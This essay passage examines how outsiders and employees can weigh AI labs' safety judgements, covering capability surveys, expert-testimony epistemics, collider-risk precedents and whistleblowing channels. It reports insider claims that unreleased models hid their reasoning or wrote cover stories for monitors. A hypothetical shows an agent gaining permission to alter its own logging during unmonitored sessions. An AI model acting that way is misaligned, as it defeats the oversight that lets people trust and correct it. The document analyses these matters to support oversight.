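Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, made the decision about Opus 4.6, not the 16 employees. Before they decided, one team wrote a report on the model's abilities and another criticised the report. Anthropic hadn't fixed in advance how many worried answers would be too many. It said only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many such answers from staff in most or all parts of its research.

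By April 2026, when it described Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had changed the threshold. A model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. The company still ran a survey, this time of 18 people, on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to those respondents, as they had in February, but this time it didn't.

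Publishing the answers without any follow-up was probably an improvement, because readers could see what people had said before anyone questioned them. But with so few people, the surveys could easily miss a real change of opinion. Five out of 18 is 28%, with an interval of about 10% to 53%, almost the same as the first answers in February. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview had improved by more than the previous trend, yet the share of staff who thought it could do a junior researcher's job did not rise in the surveys.

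Anthropic said the survey results were consistent with the model being unable to replace a junior researcher. The blogger Zvi objected that Anthropic should instead have asked whether the results ruled out that the model could replace one, and they didn't seem to.

But Anthropic had come to rely mostly on its staff's daily use of the model rather than on the survey. In that use, the model didn't seem close to being able to substitute for its researchers, particularly the senior ones. Daily use provides far more observations than the survey's 18 answers, but outsiders can't inspect those observations, and the people making them still share tools and assumptions.

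A threshold based on the speed of research is hard to apply because someone has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that the meaning of this figure was unclear. On one straightforward reading, the model is as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. Anthropic argued that doubling each person's productivity would fall well short of doubling the rate of progress, partly because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. That is plausible, but it means that a productivity survey can't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold.

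By August 2026 the speed-up had apparently moved closer to the twofold threshold. Anthropic said in its new risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), a blog post about the report, noted that the models' abilities were growing faster than a linear trend. If the true speed-up was 1.7, overestimating it by 20% would put the estimate above two. METR's doubts about how well people judge AI's effect on their own work therefore matter more now than they did in February, when the model was probably further from the threshold.

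An outside check could help. Zvi (2026) observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the August report but hadn't used it.

### Rules set in advance

Anthropic also uses small panels to judge whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, but there it publishes a rule for interpreting the answers. Experts work with the model and grade how much it helps them, from 0 to 4. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have treated top grades from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of the more dangerous of two capability levels. No expert gave the top grade. In September, Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had reached the lower level, at which it could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but not the higher level, at which it could stand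 in for rare experts.

A published rule lets outsiders check whether the lab followed it, but the lab can still change the rule. In one biology trial, people with PhDs used a model to write instructions for recovering a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 would be an important signal. In February 2026, after consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, saying this better reflected the difficulty of turning written instructions into laboratory work. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. Two months later, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which was below the old threshold but above the new one. The reason for the change may be good, but judging it requires expertise in virology.

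Other labs also leave the final judgement to insiders. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level, but someone at the company must still decide what an alert means.

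A lab can limit the harm from a wrong verdict by treating an unclear case as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. It later concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold, but still wrote the kind of sabotage risk report that its policy would have required above it. If the 16 employees had been wrong, that part of the work would already have been done.

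A lab could build the same caution into its surveys by deciding beforehand how many worried answers will trigger the stricter safeguards, and by counting the answers people give before anyone follows up. If Anthropic had set the threshold at three, its February and April surveys would both have triggered the stricter safeguards.

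## How can people who cannot check an argument decide how far to trust it?

Most people who have to act on a safety concern can't check it themselves. Board members, officials, managers from other teams and newspaper readers have to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem and focuses on a hard version in which two experts contradict each other and the novice has no opinion on the subject worth relying on.

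Goldman thought the philosopher John Hardwig went too far in arguing that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Novices usually can't share an expert's reasons for a conclusion, but they can have reasons to think that one of two experts has the better case. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

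All five are harder to use inside a lab. For example, a director with a background in finance might have to decide whether to delay a model. One specialist in reinforcement learning says a fault in training taught the model to hide bad intentions. Another, equally senior, says the fault was too small to matter.

### Listening to the argument

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. Most premises in a technical argument are esoteric, but usually some are exoteric. For example, anyone with a calculator could have caught the multiplication error in Redwood's review of OpenAI's grading fault.

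The director can also learn from how the debate goes. If one specialist answers every objection and the other keeps leaving them unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the director can't judge the answers. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

This method is biased against the worried specialist. The reassuring one can usually point to a test the model passed, while the worried one is describing something no existing test would detect. The worried specialist may therefore seem to lose the exchange even when they are right. The director could ask both of them what the test would have shown if the model were hiding something. If both agree that the model would still have passed, the test shouldn't count for either side.

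### When a second opinion adds nothing

Suppose a colleague now sides with the worried specialist. Goldman's analysis implies that the value of this second opinion depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{colleague agrees} \mid \text{concern is sound})}{P(\text{colleague agrees} \mid \text{concern is unsound})}$$

Both probabilities are conditional on the first specialist having already backed the concern. If the colleague would be just as likely to agree whether or not the concern is correct, the ratio is 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. Goldman's extreme case is a guru with devoted followers, where the followers' agreement adds no evidence however many of them there are.

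As a made-up example, suppose one in ten concerns of this kind is sound, and the first specialist backs 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the others.

| Who backs the concern | Ratio for the colleague | Chance that the concern is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist alone | – | 31% |
| Also a colleague who follows the specialist 90% of the time, right or wrong | 1 | 31% |
| Also a colleague who agrees 90% of the time when the specialist is right and 60% when wrong | 1.5 | 40% |
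| Also an equally accurate colleague who worked it out separately | 4 | 64% |

Colleagues who have seen the same chart in the same meeting are probably somewhere near the middle two rows. Goldman describes two ways their agreement could count for more. They could reach the conclusion by a separate route, for instance by analysing the raw training logs themselves, or they could think of objections the specialist hadn't considered and find that the specialist's reasons still hold. A director who hears that twelve people agree should therefore ask how each of them came to their view, because the agreement of one person who analysed the logs may be better evidence than the agreement of the other eleven.

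Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that an opinion adopted from another expert can still add evidence. For example, if a colleague has watched two specialists work for years and chosen to follow one of them, that choice is evidence about which specialist is better.

### Credentials, shares and past predictions

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them are certifying that someone has mastered what they accept. Credentials are little help to the director, since both specialists may have doctorates in machine learning, which certify very little about their grasp of hidden intentions. Field's survey found that many people working in AI had barely heard of some central safety concepts. Seniority at the lab may only show that someone is good at making models more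 capable.

Experts' interests are often easier for a novice to find out about, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites research finding that, among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But the director's two specialists have the same employer and probably the same kind of shares, so the director can't use their interests to decide which one to believe. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased, and suggests that this is the usual situation.

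The director can still consider what each specialist stands to gain. Someone with a fortune in company shares who asks for a delay is probably arguing against their own financial interest, but they may have other interests, such as making their team more important. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, which outsiders find very hard to detect, and this could be true of safety researchers too.

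Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. People can therefore learn to trust a forecaster whose predictions come true, without understanding the method.

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, but specialists make smaller predictions all the time. They might predict that a fault will reappear when the lab repeats a training run, or that the next model will fail a certain test. If a lab recorded these predictions with probabilities, its directors would know within a year or so whose were accurate. Skill at predicting test results might not carry over to predicting rare disasters, but it would be better evidence of a specialist's judgment than a confident manner.

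### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sometimes the novice has only one analysis, and it puts the danger close to zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is only the chance of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound, the full chance is:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

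In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and puts the risk at one in a thousand if it is. The total risk is then about one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound, plus one in a million (a thousandth of a thousandth) from the case where it is flawed. That is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

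One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model of biomedical journals, that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would need to be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. An argument can also fail because its model leaves out something important or the theory behind it is wrong.

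Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed risk is already almost zero, nearly any alternative is higher, so they reject the objection that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower the risk. They also reject the objection that the formula would forbid everything because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, they say, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would become about one in ten million.

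AI labs don't claim risks as low as one in a billion, and the correction is smaller for larger risks. It can still matter, because a safety argument about a new kind of model is much more likely to have a flaw than a well-checked calculation in physics. If a lab puts a risk at 0.1%, but a reader thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and that the risk would be 5% if it were, the reader's overall estimate is about 0.6%, six times the lab's figure.

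The formula also applies to alarming claims. If an employee puts the risk at 10%, and the reader thinks the employee's argument has an even chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 1%, the reader's estimate should be 5.5%. The reader distrusted the employee much more than the lab, yet the employee's figure fell by less than half while the lab's rose sixfold. Someone who distrusts everybody should therefore be more worried than the labs' reassurances imply, and can't dismiss the warnings on the basis of distrust alone.

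### Why the number of checkers matters

Having few competent checkers makes it more likely that a flaw survives, which increases the second term of the formula. Say that 1% of arguments like the lab's have a serious flaw, and that each competent checker finds 80% of such flaws. If nobody has found one, the chance that there is one anyway is:

| Number of checkers | If they miss flaws independently | If one flaw in ten is invisible to all of them |
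|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 0.0003% | 0.10% |

In the last column, checkers after the third add hardly anything, again because their errors are correlated. The remedy is a checker with a different background.

Physicists have had to decide more than once whether an experiment might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could start a runaway nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. A small group of physicists working on the bomb in secret considered the question, and one of them, Hans Bethe, soon found strong reasons to think the reaction couldn't happen. Only people with clearance could check the calculations, and most of them were helping to build the bomb.

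Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a fuller analysis in 1946, a year after the first test, which stayed secret until the 1970s. They concluded that a runaway reaction was unlikely however hot the bomb made the air. But they wanted more work done, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

They were right about the atmosphere, but bomb designers could make serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which designers at Los Alamos expected to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

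The physicists who studied the risks of particle colliders worked in public. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State in 2000, its laboratory asked a committee of physicists to review possible disasters, including the creation of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A separate group put this risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation. They argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and the stars have survived.

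That argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, far more than the risk the argument was meant to measure. The argument did contain a mistake. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, the cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the mistake was not dangerous. They could find it because the argument was public.

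The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was that it might make black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would vanish almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and if charged ones were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have got stuck in the Earth and destroyed it. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's lifetime to consume it, or others like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

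Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach but did not think the safety report should settle the question. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, though according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. A number that small is almost no guide to the real risk, because the chance that the physicists had overlooked something must have been far larger.

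| | Who did the analysis | Who could check it | When the public could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Physicists on the bomb project | Colleagues with clearance | About 30 years later |
| RHIC | A committee for the laboratory, and a separate group | Any physicist | Before the machine ran |
| LHC | A CERN physicist and a university physicist | Any physicist | Before the first collisions |
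| An unreleased AI model | The lab's staff | Colleagues with access, and sometimes an invited reviewer | When the lab chooses, and usually only in part |

An AI lab is closer to the bomb project than to the colliders. It is worse off than either in one respect, because the physicists could start from well-tested theories, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a neural network will do. AI labs also have no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays, which had already produced similar collisions in nature.

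### The warnings of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, only the last four months of them at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported 142 million views on X within about a day and a half.

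A novice can assess much of Coxon's argument. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. His reason was that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor would otherwise move faster. Judging that takes some knowledge of how companies compete, but not much knowledge of machine learning. Coxon predicted that Anthropic would compromise safety to stay ahead, but he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen it do so.

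Coxon didn't work in safety, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with him the next day, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning AI far smarter than people. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) also mentions that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make the companies' products look all-powerful.

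Coxon's finances don't fit the marketing theory very well. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Those shares might gain value from publicity about powerful AI, but would probably lose value from the halt to AI development that Senator Bernie Sanders promised to propose after reading the post. It is also hard to see Hubinger's statement as an ordinary sales pitch, since he was telling the public that his own employer had no solution to its most important problem while the company was preparing to sell them shares.

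Many more people had already signed a milder warning. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). If the four labs in Olson's count had about 11,000 employees, that could be as many as one in ten of their staff. But someone can support a slower pace without thinking extinction is likely.

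In November, *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported more specific claims from more than two dozen sources. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely, or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy whoever was monitoring it. Some feared executives would choose profits over safety, and employees at several companies thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. In the replies Mills quotes, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the claims about the models. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

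How much extra weight an insider deserves depends on the claim:

| Claim | What an insider adds | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models notice when someone is testing them | Daily observation | Largely, using public models |
| Unreleased models write cover stories | Direct observation, for those with access | Only if the lab shares transcripts |
| Senior staff are more afraid in private than they admit | What colleagues told them | Not by any ordinary means, as Open Magazine's *AI could kill us all* notes of Coxon's version |
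| AI could kill everyone within a decade | Earlier news of how fast models are improving | No, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet |

The best argument for listening to insiders is that they have seen things others haven't. Axios points out that lab employees use models weeks before the public can, and see early training results for future models months in advance. If progress is speeding up, they will find out first. Their warnings are therefore partly reports of what they have seen, and an outsider who dismisses them because the public models seem harmless is relying on older evidence.

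*Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* compares AI warnings with those of Roger Boisjoly and other engineers before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew. Like the people now warning about AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, and decision-makers often have to work with rough probabilities based on expert judgement. On this view, people also can't dismiss the AI warnings as tiny probabilities of enormous disasters, because the probabilities that experts give aren't tiny.

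But Challenger is famous because the engineers were right, and people rarely remember a warning that came to nothing. The people who warn about AI are also a selected group. Someone who thinks AI will be an ordinary technology is less likely to join a frontier lab, and an employee who isn't worried has little reason to resign in public or call a reporter. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, from an earlier wave of resignations in February 2026, noted that most people at the companies still expected to steer the technology without great harm to society. The two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff, and readers can't tell whether they are the few who have used the strongest models or the few most willing to talk to Axios.

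Insiders also influence each other. Axios describes an Anthropic employee who works with the models all day, then spends nights and weekends with similar people discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humanity. When people like this agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Their shared assumptions can encourage recklessness as well as alarm. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

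Insiders therefore deserve much more trust about what current models do than about whether AI will cause extinction. Coxon's and Hubinger's estimates of extinction risk depend on long arguments about future systems, and their access to current models helps with only part of those arguments. But a reader who gives the estimates half weight, as in the 10% example above, still faces a risk far higher than anyone would accept from a particle collider.

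### What 4,000 researchers worry about

A much larger group of researchers had other priorities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had written papers on AI. Only 3.4% named existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, as their single biggest worry. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). Separately, 87% said that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks.

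The 3.4% counts only answers sorted under existential risk, so it can leave out people who take extinction seriously. Someone could put the risk at 5% and still answer "jobs" because they are a more immediate worry. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, but the true total may be lower because one answer could count in up to three categories.

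O'Donovan and colleagues published the results in March 2026 but ran the survey in June and July 2024, so respondents hadn't seen any of the models that Coxon or Mills's sources were talking about. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or other research organisations, and the sample included people who only apply AI in other sciences. Of the people invited, 7.6% started the survey, which the paper reports as its response rate, and 5.3% finished it.

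O'Donovan and colleagues think their results fit the pattern Collins and Evans described, in which the people closest to the work are the least certain. Their survey doesn't test this for frontier labs, because it didn't compare the labs' staff with everyone else. It found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI. This makes it harder to believe that working in industry is enough to make people alarmed, though few of those respondents may have worked at a frontier lab.

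Goldman's standard doesn't automatically give the views of 4,260 researchers more weight than those of a few dozen insiders. The researchers' views are probably less dependent on each other, but most of the researchers had no access to the evidence in question. Their answers are good evidence that extinction wasn't the wider field's main concern in 2024, but they don't help much in judging whether an unreleased model in 2026 is hiding its reasoning.

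A more useful survey would ask lab staff and outside researchers the same questions after both groups had used the same unreleased models. If the outsiders became as worried as the insiders, access would explain much of the difference. If they stayed calm, selection and shared assumptions would be more likely explanations. The survey could also ask everyone for predictions about the next year, such as how often a model will hide that it broke a rule in a specified test. By the end of that year, even the director with a background in finance could see which group's predictions had been right.

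## Whom should an employee with a concern consult?

An employee who asks a colleague "Is this dangerous?" is asking several questions, and the colleague may be able to answer only one. It helps to split the concern into four questions: what happened, what it does technically, how serious that would be, and whether it breaks a rule or a promise.

### Splitting up a concern

In a hypothetical case, a lab lets an AI agent write code on the lab's own systems. A second model, the monitor, is meant to read everything the agent does and flag anything suspicious. An engineer discovers that for five weeks the monitor has skipped every session longer than six hours, about 2,000 sessions. The agent asked for wider permissions than its task seemed to need in 12 of the skipped sessions (0.6%) and in 120 of the 60,000 sessions the monitor read (0.2%). The engineer fears that the agent behaves worse when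 it isn't monitored.

The colleague who looks after the monitor can find out what happened. They confirm the counts and trace the gap to a software update that made the monitor stop processing very long records.

A specialist in agents' behaviour then considers whether the missing monitor changed anything. All the skipped sessions were long, and long tasks may need more permissions. Before the fault, the monitor had checked 2,400 long sessions, and the agent had made such requests in 14 of them, also about 0.6%. Task length is therefore enough to explain the difference.

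How serious the concern is depends on what the permissions allowed. A security engineer finds that the lab's systems refused nine of the 12 requests. Two of the other three let the agent read some test data, and the third let it change which of its own actions the system recorded. The engineer was at first worried about everything the agent does in private, but now mainly needs to know what it did in one session after it got that permission. Someone still has to find that out, preferably from a copy of the records that the agent couldn't edit.

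The lab had also published a promise to monitor all internal use of its agents. A lawyer can see that the lab broke this promise for five weeks, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

| Question | Best adviser | Access the adviser needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The colleague who looks after the monitor | Logs and the history of changes to the monitor |
| What does it do technically? | A specialist in agents' behaviour, ideally from another team | Records of long sessions from before and during the fault |
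| How serious is it? | A security engineer, with someone who studies AI control | The permissions granted and a full record of the worrying session |
| Does it break a rule or promise? | A lawyer who knows AI law | The lab's published commitments and a reliable account of what happened |

It helps to establish what happened first. If the monitor had in fact read the long sessions and stored the results elsewhere, nobody would need to debate the other questions. Once the facts are clear, the lawyer can start work without waiting for the specialists to agree.

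### Asking colleagues

"Did the monitor read the long sessions?" is an ordinary question about a bug, and the people who ran the work can often answer it in minutes. But they may be embarrassed by the fault, and they could fix it and close the ticket without ever looking at the 2,000 sessions. The engineer should therefore ask whether anyone will read them.

A specialist on another team has less at stake. The hidden-profile experiments suggest it is best to give them the two percentages and let them think of explanations before they hear the engineer's theory. If the specialist isn't cleared for the project, the engineer may still be able to ask about method, such as how to tell whether a missing monitor had changed an agent's behaviour. The answer, "compare sessions of the same length", needn't reveal anything about the project.

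The lab's safety lead probably knows less about this monitor than either of them, but has more power. The lead may be able to give the specialist access, get the skipped sessions checked or delay a release, and may remember similar faults. The lead may also have approved the monitoring system or assured the board that it worked. If the lead says "it's fine", the engineer can ask what evidence would change the lead's mind and whether anyone has looked for it.

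### The lab's formal channel

In its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) handles safety concerns quite differently from misconduct.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to raise it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or the anonymous Integrity Line | Often best in normal work discussions, but Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| What OpenAI tries to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
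| How | Investigators gather documents and interview people | Compliance reviews it with subject experts, which is "not considered a formal investigation" |
| When the employee hears back | Acknowledgement within two business days, and normally an update within 30 days | When the review ends, with no set time limit |

OpenAI prefers normal discussions for safety concerns because evaluating them "can be a high context endeavor". If an employee uses the formal channel, Compliance can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. It can also conclude that appropriate people made the decision, in which case the employee may not learn whether the decision was correct. If only eight people understand the issue, the experts Compliance consults may be the ones who made the decision.

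How the employee describes the problem also matters. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but it treats breaking the law or deliberately breaking its AI safety policies as misconduct. An accidental gap in monitoring would probably get the lighter review given to safety concerns, unless it also broke the law. The employee can raise both possibilities in the same report.

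Employees don't have to be certain about a concern before they raise it. OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Four companies gave a similar assurance about their own policies in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies on safety (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

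Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety rules. A danger that breaks none of those rules seems to fall outside it. For Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) cites only Google's general code of conduct. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Google's parent company didn't respond when a reporter asked whether it would publish an AI whistleblowing policy.

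Many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy, AIWI said in its 2025 campaign to get the policies published. One reason for distrust at OpenAI was that reports went through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company. OpenAI's 2026 policy gives the central role to Compliance, which AIWI welcomed as a partial solution. A news report quoted in AIWI's *Press Coverage and Media Appearances* said OpenAI had at least partly adopted eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

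Other conduct by AI companies makes them harder to trust. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, and that one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, OpenAI's security team also built a version of ChatGPT that compared news articles with internal messages to identify who could have leaked to the press. Tracing a report to the Integrity Line is different, because OpenAI says it can't see identifying metadata there. But if only five people knew that the monitor had failed, their manager could guess who reported it without metadata.

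### Third Opinion

An employee who wants an outsider's view can try Third Opinion, which AIWI describes roughly like this:

1. The employee writes a question that contains nothing confidential and doesn't identify them or their lab. They submit it through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from.
2. They receive a login. AIWI stores no email address, so they have to log back in every day or two to check for a reply.
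3. In an anonymous call, AIWI helps them improve the question and choose experts. It probably doesn't have the right expert waiting, so it recruits people for each case, including any the employee suggests.
4. The experts see the question only after agreeing to keep it confidential. Getting their answers can take several weeks.
5. AIWI relays follow-up questions and replies.
6. It deletes everything after 21 days of inactivity. An employee who is still worried can ask for an introduction to a support organisation.

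AIWI illustrates this with an invented employee, Tom, whose lab doesn't publish the results of its model evaluations. He first asks whether it should. AIWI helps him ask instead what a lab should consider when deciding whether to publish, and what leading labs have done in public. Researchers answer over three weeks, and Tom uses their advice to persuade his team to change its policy.

Tom's question suits the service because nobody needs to see inside his lab to answer it. The monitoring fault is harder:

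| Question | What an expert could offer | Who might recognise the source |
|---|---|---|
| How worrying is a gap in the monitoring of AI agents? | General principles | Nobody |
| An agent asks for more permissions in unmonitored sessions. How could a lab tell whether the missing monitor is the cause? | A useful test, such as comparing sessions of the same length | Possibly colleagues who know about the fault |
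| For five weeks a monitor skipped sessions over six hours, and the agent's requests tripled. Is this serious? | A more specific opinion, but still without seeing the records | Everyone who worked on the fault |

The last version would break the rules of AIWI, which tells employees to imagine a knowledgeable teammate reading the question and trying to work out who sent it. The middle version is probably the best compromise. The expert provides the test, and the engineer runs it inside the lab without sending any data out. But the test doesn't help much if the engineer can't get the records.

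AIWI lets employees control which experts see a question, and suggests that they disguise their writing style with an AI model that runs on their own computer. It doesn't guarantee that it can find an expert or that the expert will be right. Three weeks may be too long if the lab is about to release the model, although AIWI tries to work faster in urgent cases.

AIWI was still offering Third Opinion in July 2026. The service is free and looks carefully designed, but outsiders can't tell how well it works because AIWI doesn't seem to have published how many questions it has received, how often it found a suitable expert or whether the advice proved correct.

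### Lawyers and support organisations

Speaking up can be risky. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries and found that 57–67% suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases where the facts were unclear). Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57%.

AIWI therefore advises getting legal help early, even before raising a concern internally. That seems excessive for asking a colleague whether a monitor skipped some sessions, but it is much more sensible before copying documents, contacting anyone outside the company or accusing a manager of hiding the fault.

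A lawyer can also hear facts that Third Opinion can't. Conversations between a lawyer and a client are normally privileged, so a court can't usually force either of them to reveal what they said. *Contact Hub*, AIWI's directory of support organisations, warns that AIWI's conversations with insiders have no such protection and tells insiders to leave out the details of their concern.

The directory includes Whistleblower Aid and Protect. Whistleblower Aid represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and about half its cases are in technology. Protect advises on around 3,000 British cases a year. Psst stores encrypted reports and matches similar ones from different people. Matching could be useful in a lab that compartmentalises its work, where one employee might know about the failed monitor and another about the strange permission request.

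AIWI acknowledges that most of these organisations have no AI specialists of their own. Where the law allows, it introduces them to the experts it found through Third Opinion. For a highly technical concern, consulting both is probably better than consulting either alone, because the lawyer can help decide what the expert may safely see.

### What the law asks of someone who is unsure

Any employee has protection for reporting a violation of California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, such as a large developer failing to follow its own published safety framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But if a catastrophic danger breaks no law, the Act protects only "covered employees" who report it, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

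Either way, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, but they don't have to be right. The engineer in the example has good grounds for reporting a violation, because the lab promised to monitor every session and the logs show that it didn't.

Reporting a catastrophic danger would be much harder. The Act requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. One odd permission request is far from enough to show such a risk.

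LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a commentary by Abra Ganz and AIWI's Karl Koch, notes that covered employees may use the company's anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger. But if the company identifies them and retaliates, the Act protects them only if they also had reasonable cause for that belief. An honest employee who found nobody able to judge the concern could therefore be allowed to report it but not be protected from retaliation. An expert's written opinion would presumably help to show reasonable cause, but wouldn't guarantee it.

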